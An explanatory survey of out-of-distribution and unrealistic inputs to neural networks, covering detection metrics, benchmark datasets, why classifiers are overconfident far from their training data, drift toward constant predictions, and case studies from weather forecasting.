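# Out-of-distribution and unrealistic inputs to neural networks, and how to estimate an input's realism

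## What counts as an out-of-distribution or unrealistic input?

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the program gives good answers on a collection of examples. Statisticians regard such a collection as a sample from some process, such as people taking photographs and someone choosing which to keep. The training distribution is that process treated as a probability distribution. An input that could plausibly have come from it is in-distribution, and an input that comes from another distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). The distinction matters because the usual way of measuring a network's accuracy assumes that the test and training inputs come from the same distribution. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) point out in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* that, without further assumptions, a low error rate on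 one distribution can't be used to estimate the error rate on another.

An input's realism is separate from whether it resembles a network's training data. An input is unrealistic if a particular process, such as cameras on a road or the users of a chatbot, would practically never produce it. For example, a photograph of a house number is realistic as the output of a street camera but unrealistic as the output of a microscope, whether or not it resembles the training data.

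### Four pictures and one classifier

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, computes ten raw scores for each picture, one per class. These scores are called logits. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives ten positive numbers that sum to one. The largest is the softmax confidence. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the top logit rises to 5, the confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many high-confidence answers to this exponential, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the output.

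Suppose we give the classifier four pictures: a dog on a lawn, a dog in heavy snow, an apple, and a square of random noise in which each pixel value is drawn independently from a bell curve. The dog on the lawn is in-distribution. The dog in snow looks different from most of the training pictures, but one of the classifier's labels is still correct for it. None of the labels is correct for the apple or the noise, and no camera pointed at a scene would produce the noise.

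The classifier gives an answer for all four pictures because its ten probabilities sum to one for any input. When Shafaei and colleagues showed one noise image to five well-known networks, the top answers were chain-link fence, poncho, chain mail, window screen and cardigan. Adding an eleventh class for "none of these" is difficult, as Shafaei and colleagues explain, because somebody has to define the class and collect examples that cover it, and "everything else" is a very large category. Learning it also requires a considerably more complex model.

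### Changed inputs and changed classes

The snowy dog is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $x$ differs between training and use, $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$, while the distribution of labels $y$ given an input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Snow changes the pixels, but anyone labelling the picture would still write "dog". The apple is a case of semantic shift, in which the class itself is new. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines this as training and test data having no labels in common, so every test label had probability zero in training.

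New kinds of object and changes in viewing conditions usually call for opposite behaviour. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose vision system learned to recognise cars by day. If a bicycle appears, the system should flag an unknown object. At night, it should still recognise cars, though its accuracy may well drop and a warning would be useful.

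What counts as out-of-distribution depends on the task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that "snow" and "beach" are labels in ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled photographs, but might be only background in another collection. Terminology also varies. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between inputs and labels, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "concept shift" for cases where new knowledge changes the definition of a label.

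Researchers also disagree about whether the snowy dog is OOD at all. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, count a blurry dog as in-distribution because its label is still on the list. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that most work on OOD detection counts only new classes as OOD. They allow exceptions, such as medical classifiers and game-playing agents, whose designers may want them to refuse every input that differs from the training data in any way. Shafaei and colleagues use the statistical sense, in which even a known object from an unseen viewpoint breaks the assumption that training and test inputs share a distribution. The statistical sense fits questions about realism better, because those questions also arise for inputs that come with no list of classes, such as the messages people type to a chatbot.

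Even the statistical sense has a weak and a strong form. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* counts any difference between the two distributions. If dogs make up a tenth of the training pictures and half of the test pictures, the test data are OOD, even though every picture could have come from either set. The definition that Zhang and colleagues propose requires some region to contain nearly all of the new distribution and almost none of the old one. Many real cases fall between these, and a single picture doesn't show which distribution produced it, so a method that judges one input at a time can only guess where it came from.

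Random noise doesn't fit clearly into either kind of shift, because it has no label to keep or change. Benchmark builders tend to group it with images that are very different from the training data. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) groups Gaussian noise with house numbers, textures, and indoor and outdoor scenes. That may be fine for testing a classifier, but it hides the fact that house numbers are more realistic than noise, since people photograph them every day.

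Images of known classes can also be unrealistic. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of how networks handle bad weather. It consists of ordinary photographs to which a program adds noise, blur, digital distortions or weather such as snow and frost. An earlier version from 2018 has 15 such corruptions at five strengths each, and its fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like textures. No camera took the corrupted pictures, so a good result on them is evidence about real fog only to the extent that computed fog resembles it.

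### Rare, unfamiliar, impossible, adversarial

Four properties of strange inputs are easy to run together, and each is a relation to something different. Rarity is relative to the process that delivers the inputs. Unfamiliarity is relative to the training data. Physical impossibility is a matter of the laws of nature, and an input is adversarial when someone has constructed it to make a network err. An input can have any one of these and lack another:

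| Input | What it is | What it is not |
|---|---|---|
| An overturned lorry, for a driving network whose makers collected many such pictures | Rare | Unfamiliar |
| A bicycle, for a network that has only ever seen cars | Unfamiliar | Rare |
| A car whose shadow falls towards the sun | Physically impossible | Adversarial |
| A road sign with a sticker that someone designed to mislead a network | Adversarial | Physically impossible |

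Confusing rare inputs with unrealistic ones is probably the most dangerous mistake here. A child running across a motorway is rare but realistic, and a driving system has to cope with it. Discarding test cases because they seem improbable risks removing the ones most worth running.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Yang and colleagues classify them as covariate shift, which makes sense because the pixels have changed but the correct label has not. Shafaei and colleagues treat them as a separate category. Whether an input is OOD doesn't depend on which network receives it, whereas an adversarial image exploits the particular biases of a family of networks (though the same perturbation often fools several architectures). An adversarial image can look normal to a person, so a realism estimator may well rate it as ordinary.

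### Density, and the models that estimate it

Probability density would be a natural measure of how ordinary an input is. Any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, so a density gives probability per unit of volume. Multiplying the density by the volume of a small region gives roughly the probability of landing there. A density is not a probability, so it can exceed one. For example, a number distributed evenly between 0 and 0.1 has a density of 10 in that interval. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Nobody knows the density of photographs over that space, so a model has to estimate it.

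The classifier estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the picture, which doesn't determine how common the picture is. A generative model learns to produce new data resembling its training data. A density model is a generative model that also computes a density for any input, usually called the input's likelihood. Some generative models can't compute densities, such as a generative adversarial network, which trains a network to generate pictures against a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones.

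*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) names two families of models that approximate the density explicitly: autoregressive models, which predict an image piece by piece, and flow-based models, which transform images into simple noise and back. Researchers hope these models will assign high likelihoods to familiar inputs and low likelihoods to unfamiliar ones, but the models often fail to do so.

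### How to score a detector

A detector gives each input a score for how suspicious it looks and flags the input as OOD when the score reaches a threshold. The score can come from a density model, the classifier's softmax confidence, or any other source. The true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags.

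Suppose the suspicion score is one minus the softmax confidence, and that seven inputs get these invented scores:

| Input | Origin | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | OOD | 0.55 |
| Mountain | OOD | 0.45 |
| Frog, partly hidden | In-distribution | 0.40 |
| Deer at a distance | In-distribution | 0.20 |
| Noise | OOD | 0.10 |
| Dog | In-distribution | 0.05 |
| Ship | In-distribution | 0.01 |

With the threshold at 0.30, the detector flags the apple, the mountain and the frog. It catches two of the three OOD inputs, a true positive rate of 0.67, and wrongly flags one of the four ordinary pictures, a false positive rate of 0.25. The detector catches the noise as well only if the threshold is lowered to 0.10, but then it wrongly flags the deer too, and the false positive rate rises to 0.5.

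AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a detector without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one, so we can compute it by counting pairs. Three OOD inputs and four ordinary ones make 12 pairs. The apple and the mountain each outrank all four ordinary pictures, and the noise outranks two, so the OOD input scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give in-distribution inputs higher scores than OOD ones.

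No single number fully describes a detector's performance. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input greatly outnumbers the other. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and 100 of its 100,000 inputs are OOD. It catches 95 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms are wrong. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. Readers need to check which inputs a paper calls positive, because swapping the two groups and reversing the scores can change this rate, even though it leaves AUROC unchanged.

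### The standard image sets, near and far

Much of the evidence on detectors comes from a few small image sets. The sizes for the CIFAR sets and SVHN come from *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021).

| Set | Contents | Training / test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 50,000 / 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday things and creatures, 100 classes in 20 groups | 50,000 / 10,000 |
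| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | 73,257 / 26,032 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | About 200,000 in all |

In a typical experiment, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and use another as the OOD inputs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes, but their images come from the same larger collection and look much alike. *OODformer* (2021) points out similar classes, such as "truck" in CIFAR-10 and "pickup-truck" in CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is therefore a near-OOD set for a CIFAR-10 classifier, meaning that it closely resembles the training data. SVHN and MNIST are far-OOD sets, meaning that they plainly differ from the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022) distinguished the two by the kind of shift from the training data, with near-OOD images having only new classes and far-OOD images also looking obviously different.

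Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, but not always. Zhang and colleagues found that plain softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 0.88 on the near group and 0.91 on the far group for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but 0.80 and 0.78 for a CIFAR-100 classifier. On ImageNet, the figures are 0.76 and 0.85, but that gap is partly a result of how the OOD sets were grouped. Zhang and colleagues could not sort the sets by meaning for ImageNet's thousand varied classes, so they sorted them by how hard they were to detect. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows this convention.

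Another reason to be somewhat suspicious of far-OOD results is that a detector can do well on house numbers just by detecting that the pictures have a different visual style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors relied so heavily on such cues that they could easily flag known classes in an unfamiliar style as OOD, as in the snowy dog example. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) argues that near-OOD classes are the more relevant test for safety-critical systems. That seems right, since a road camera is much more likely to record an unknown vehicle than a page of handwritten digits.

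Tests on small pictures can also overstate how well a method works. Wang and colleagues tested Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier on an extra collection of unrelated pictures so that it learns to make low-confidence predictions on them. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the method raised the average AUROC on the OOD sets from 0.94 to 0.99. On their large-scale benchmark, it lowered the average from 0.83 to 0.79 with one extra collection and to 0.72 with another. They attribute the difference to the extra pictures in the small-scale experiments, which happened to overlap with the OOD test pictures, and to the difficulty of finding a collection that covers the OOD inputs a classifier will encounter when the training set is as varied as ImageNet.

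## Why do networks go wrong far from their training data?

Training adjusts a network's numbers, called weights, to fit the training examples, without checking the network's outputs on other inputs. This hardly matters for inputs close to the examples, because a small change in the input usually changes the output only a little. But fitting the examples doesn't ensure that the network's outputs are reasonable for inputs far from them. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images. If a scene is brighter than any in the training set, the controller might output an extreme voltage.

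Fitting a curve shows how this happens. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the standard building block of many networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A small network of ReLUs can only produce a chain of straight segments. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with twelve ReLUs to compute $x^2$ from examples between −3 and 3. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 150 raised the number of corners in the chain only from 10 to 12, but reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly improved the placement of the corners.

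There are no training examples beyond $x = 3$ to create another corner, so the last straight segment continues. The slope of $x^2$ at $x = 3$ is 6, so the network's output is roughly $6x - 9$. This gives 27 instead of 36 at $x = 6$, and 591 instead of 10,000 at $x = 100$.

Distance from the training data doesn't cause errors by itself. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on the absolute value $|x|$ extrapolates almost perfectly when the training range includes the corner at zero, because the true function, unlike most, continues in a straight line beyond that range.

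### Why confidence can approach one

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyzes how linear extrapolation affects a classifier. A ReLU classifier divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Convolutional layers and the usual pooling layers preserve this property.

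The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually stay in one region for good. There, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. One class has the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into certainty:

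$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The theorem holds for almost every direction; the exceptions are those where two classes tie for the largest slope. It also requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate.

Suppose a classifier with two classes takes a single number $x$ as input, and all its training inputs lay between 0 and 4. If the logit of class A exceeds that of class B by $0.5x + 1$, the confidence in A is $1/(1 + e^{-(0.5x+1)})$. At $x = 2$, the logit difference is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. At $x = 10$, the difference is 6 and the confidence is 0.998. At $x = 40$, the difference is 21 and the confidence is within a billionth of 1. The classifier is therefore most confident about inputs far from any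 it was trained on.

Rescaling the outputs doesn't solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides every logit by a constant. Dividing by 10 lowers the confidence at $x = 40$ to 0.89, but at $x = 400$ the confidence is again almost 1.

Some other kinds of classifier don't have this problem. A radial basis function network computes each class score as a weighted sum of bumps that are centred on the training points and fade with distance. Far from all the training points, every score is close to zero, so a ten-class classifier gives each class a probability of about 0.1. Swapping ReLU for a smoother unit isn't enough to fix the problem, though. Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ with networks built from GELU units, which are standard in transformers, and in 14 of 15 cases the output grew without limit in both directions.

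The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so it doesn't guarantee confident answers to meaningless images within that range. To test image classifiers, Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by a growing factor until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so most of the results were no longer valid images. But when they moved the CIFAR-10 results back into the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

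### Training the classifier on noise

As a remedy, Hein and colleagues propose penalising the classifier during training for being confident on noise. Each training batch is half ordinary pictures and half noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training pictures or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. A stronger version changes each noise image before applying the penalty. It searches for the variant on which the classifier is most confident, changing any pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

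The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. If nothing in an input favors any of the ten classes, the confidence should be 0.1. "Adversarial noise" is noise that a search has altered to raise the confidence.

| Test inputs | Ordinary training | Penalty on noise | Penalty on worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
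| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

The stronger penalty works very well on noise without reducing accuracy (the test error was 8.4%, against 8.9% with ordinary training). It also helps a lot with house numbers, which neither classifier saw in training. It doesn't help with CIFAR-100 or the classrooms, which look most like the training data.

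The penalty also doesn't remove the effect that the theorem describes. With the penalty, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can solve the problem.

### Fooling images

Researchers had known for some years that classifiers could be certain about meaningless pictures. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find such pictures. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class, alters an image at random, and replaces a class's best image if the classifier is more confident that the altered one belongs to that class. They ran it on two classifiers, one trained on MNIST and one on ImageNet, and evolved the images in two ways. Direct encoding changes individual pixels,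 which produces images that look like television static. Indirect encoding evolves a small program that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular patterns.

In fewer than 50 generations, the MNIST classifier was 99.99% confident that the static, and soon after the patterns, showed digits that no person could see in them. The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across its 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, though it reached at least 99% for 45 of them. With patterns, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for natural pictures.

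Many of the patterns contain some detail of their supposed class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this happens because a classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that real pictures occupy. An image deep inside the region gets a high confidence even if it is nothing like any training picture. They suggested discounting that confidence wherever a density model gives the image a low probability, but in 2014 no such model worked well enough on pictures as varied as ImageNet's.

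Some of the images fooled more than one network. Another ImageNet architecture gave the same top label to 20.7% of 1,000 patterns evolved to fool GoogLeNet. Evolution also fooled the averaged predictions of three architectures, finding patterns with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

Retraining with the fooling images as an extra class helped on ImageNet but not on MNIST. On MNIST, evolution was still finding new fooling images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. It's unclear how much the ImageNet result proves, because the retrained classifier also put 45 out of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of pattern generator into the "fooling" class. It had learned to spot the generator's style, so images from a different generator might well have fooled it.

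All of these images came from a deliberate search. They prove that confident mistakes exist, but they are little evidence of how often a classifier makes them on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has optimised.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

On inputs of that sort, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found almost the opposite pattern. As inputs moved further from the training data, predictions often became more alike and drifted towards one fixed answer. That answer was close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that gives the lowest average loss on the training data if the network has to ignore its input:

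$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of the $i$-th training example and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Kang and colleagues tested three losses, each with its own best constant:

| Loss | What the network predicts | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | The share of each class in the training labels |
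| Mean squared error | The reward for each possible action | The average reward for each action |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A mean and a spread | The mean and spread of all the training labels |

The eight training datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet, household objects, skin lesions, faces labelled by age, two image sets whose test pictures show new subtypes of known classes, and Amazon reviews. The new inputs included blurred faces, sketches of ImageNet objects and skin images from patients in other countries.

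To measure how far a new dataset had shifted, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The OOD score was the average probability the classifier gave that an input from the new dataset came from that dataset, where 0.5 means that the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 means that they separate perfectly. The network's predictions tended to be closer to the best constant when the score was higher. This held across the losses, for both text and images, and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

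The measurement has weaknesses, some of which Kang and colleagues point out. A batch of training pictures that all share some feature would get a high OOD score, even though the network would handle them well. The distances are also averages over whole datasets, so individual inputs may behave differently. For the Amazon dataset, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified, to enlarge the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they're wrong, so this probably exaggerated the drift for that dataset.

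In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a bias, a learned constant that doesn't depend on the input. Trained weight matrices respond mainly to the few directions along which the features of training inputs lie. An unfamiliar input's features point partly in other directions, so the product is smaller. The signal shrinks further at each layer, until the biases determine most of the output. When they computed what the later layers produce from the biases alone, the result closely matched the best constant, the single prediction that minimizes average loss on the training data.

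For example, suppose a classifier has two equally common classes, and its features normally put the correct class's logit 4 above the other's, for a confidence of 0.98. If the signal from those features shrinks to a quarter of its normal strength, the gap falls to 1 and the confidence to 0.73. With no signal, the confidence is 0.5.

In networks that predict a mean and a spread, the predicted spread grew as the inputs became stranger. This is evidence against the explanation that outputs merely get smaller, which would lower a classifier's confidence even if the best constant played no special role.

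Drifting towards the best constant isn't always cautious. If 99% of the scans in a training set were healthy, the best constant for a diagnostic classifier would be "healthy" with a probability of 0.99. A scan from an unfamiliar machine might then push the classifier towards that answer.

The pattern also has exceptions. Adversarial MNIST digits produced larger features than ordinary ones and moved the predictions further from the constant. Kang and colleagues suspect that the adversarial changes align the features with the weights. The second exception is more worrying because it involved no attacker. A network that estimates age from a face drifted towards the constant on blurry faces, but moved away from it on faces with impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

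### Making the default answer a cautious one

If a network tends to fall back on the constant output that minimizes its average training loss, its designers can choose a loss for which that output is harmless. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a task where a network can classify a picture or abstain. A correct class scores +1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0, so classifying has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

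In one experiment, a network was trained to predict the reward for naming each class and for abstaining, and the option with the highest prediction was chosen. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class is right one time in ten, which gives an average reward of $(1 - 9 \times 4)/10 = -3.5$. The best constant prediction therefore favours abstaining, and a network that drifts towards it on strange inputs should abstain more often on them.

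It did so on all four datasets tested. It earned about the same reward as an ordinary classifier on familiar inputs, and its advantage grew as the inputs became stranger. The ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because the right answer during its training was always one of the classes. Kang and colleagues don't claim that their method of abstaining is the best, and the age estimator shows that the drift it relies on doesn't always happen.

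### Do the two findings conflict?

Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues experimented on pictures and text that stay within a normal range. Their mathematical analysis of the drift also assumes that no input has a length greater than one. Both effects can occur in the same network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the logits by 100. If an unfamiliar direction gives only a hundredth of the usual signal, the network will be unsure about an input of normal size in that direction and confident about one a hundred times larger.

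The table of CIFAR-10 classifiers also shows both patterns. With ordinary training, average confidence fell from 0.949 on familiar pictures to 0.825 on noise and 0.764 on CIFAR-100, the direction Kang and colleagues would predict. It rose to 1.000 on noise that a search had altered. Even 0.764 is far above the 0.1 confidence of the best constant prediction. A classifier's confidence can fall as predicted and still be much too high, since none of its labels is correct for a CIFAR-100 picture.

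Rocha and colleagues also think both findings are right in their own settings, but part of their explanation doesn't work. They correctly note that softmax outputs can't diverge, unlike the outputs of a network that predicts an unrestricted number. But the theorem only requires a softmax output to approach one, which is a valid probability.

Normalisation layers make a difference along a ray. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, which largely cancels the effect of a larger input. Ziomek and colleagues proved that, in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single such layer keeps the expected output within a finite bound for any input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs of unlimited size. They also trained small networks on real data from proteins with a small surface area and tested them on proteins with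 a larger one. The networks explained about 50% of the variance in the target quantity with layer normalisation and 31% without it.

Ziomek and colleagues stress that a bounded output can still be wrong. A bound on the logits may also be too high to help, since a logit lead capped at 6 still allows a confidence of 0.998. Normalisation doesn't seem to cause the drift towards a constant. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in the features of networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither.

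### What large pretrained models do

Recent work on large pretrained models mostly measures calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is correct on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with extensive pretraining (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer).

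The recent models that Hekler and colleagues tested were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average, compared with 3.8 points for the less accurate Vision Transformer. As the researchers corrupted the pictures more heavily, the older models became extremely overconfident, while the recent ones became better calibrated.

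This improvement doesn't mean that the recent models recognise unfamiliar inputs. In all six, confidence rose relative to accuracy as the pictures got worse. The recent models started too cautious, so this rise brought them closer to the right level. Confidence can rise relative to accuracy when both fall, if accuracy falls faster, so the result is compatible with a drift towards the constant but isn't evidence for it. The result may not hold in other fields. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new.

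Correcting a network's initial underconfidence can make its confidence less reliable on corrupted pictures. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's average gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary pictures from 9.4 points to 1.6, but it widened EVA's gap on the most heavily corrupted pictures by 3.4 points.

Models that match images with text behave differently again. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw similarity scores of two such models, CLIP and SigLIP, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes. This has more to do with the scale of the scores than with a drift towards a constant, because multiplying all the scores by a suitable number restores confident predictions.

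The clearest evidence for a default answer in a large pretrained model comes from text. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B, now an old language model, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Developers train such a model on a broad collection of text, then fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples. Some of those examples ask about things the model never learned. It can't work out the answers, but it can reduce its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions usually get. The researchers predicted that the model would later give the same "blind guess" to other unfamiliar questions.

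In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions approached the same split. Rewards had a similar effect. With +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored −3, and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

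The choice of which fine-tuning examples to label "I don't know" mattered more than the number of them. On a set of trivia questions, the researchers gave this label to the unfamiliar examples, and the model learned to answer "I don't know" mainly to unfamiliar questions. When they assigned the same number of labels at random, the model gave that answer equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions. To use this method, developers have to identify which examples are unfamiliar to the model before they fine-tune it.

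## Which failures have been seen in science, medicine and driving?

Outsiders rarely know what a network's training data left out, so they usually can't establish that an unfamiliar input caused a mistake in everyday use. Weather research is an exception because weather models are trained on public records. Researchers can delete one kind of event from the records, retrain the model and test it on events of that kind.

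### A weather model without major hurricanes

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a forecast for several days. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

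Sun and colleagues removed every sample in which the sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another on an equally small set that kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random weights.

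The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 mph in one day. The two versions trained on data that included strong storms forecast this intensification about a day late, but in almost all of their forecasts the pressure fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. The version trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Its forecast looked like an ordinary one for a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign of an error.

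When the forecasts began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in the reduced training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken towards the intensities it had been trained on. Kang and colleagues found a similar drift towards typical training answers in other networks, though the cause may be different. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

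The usual accuracy scores didn't reveal the problem, because all three versions did about equally well on global weather, weaker storms and the tracks of the strongest storms.

The results also show that whether a storm is unfamiliar to the model depends on more than its pressure. The reduced training data still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in physics. Condensing water powers a tropical cyclone, whose strongest winds blow near its centre, whereas storms at higher latitudes develop differently and have different wind patterns. Removing the strong tropical cyclones from only one ocean did much less harm, because the model could learn from similar ones elsewhere. A version trained without any from the Western Pacific performed about as well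 as the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model, partly because it took little compute to train. They expect other models to have the same weakness but didn't show that they do. Newer models forecast real cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones, and the operational ones improved on a leading physics-based forecast by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. But that study compared existing models and didn't control what they were trained on, so it doesn't show whether they could forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data.

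### Artificial weather that a network handled well

Unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to bad answers. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, another network trained on ERA5, on four artificial problems. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and corrected the network's output at each step so that this average would stay constant. Then they added a disturbance in one region. They expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, since nothing in the training ruled that out.

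The disturbances instead spread at physically sensible speeds. In one experiment, Hakim and Masanam created an area of low pressure in the middle of the atmosphere without the winds that would normally circulate around it. After an hour, air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours the speed was about 10 metres per second and the wind was turning clockwise, and after six it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, as the Earth's rotation requires. In another experiment, disturbances in the subtropical Atlantic weaker than about 5 hPa didn't intensify, and stronger ones grew into hurricanes. When the humidity was set to zero, a storm that had grown rapidly decayed instead, which is the correct result even though an atmosphere without water vapour is extremely unrealistic.

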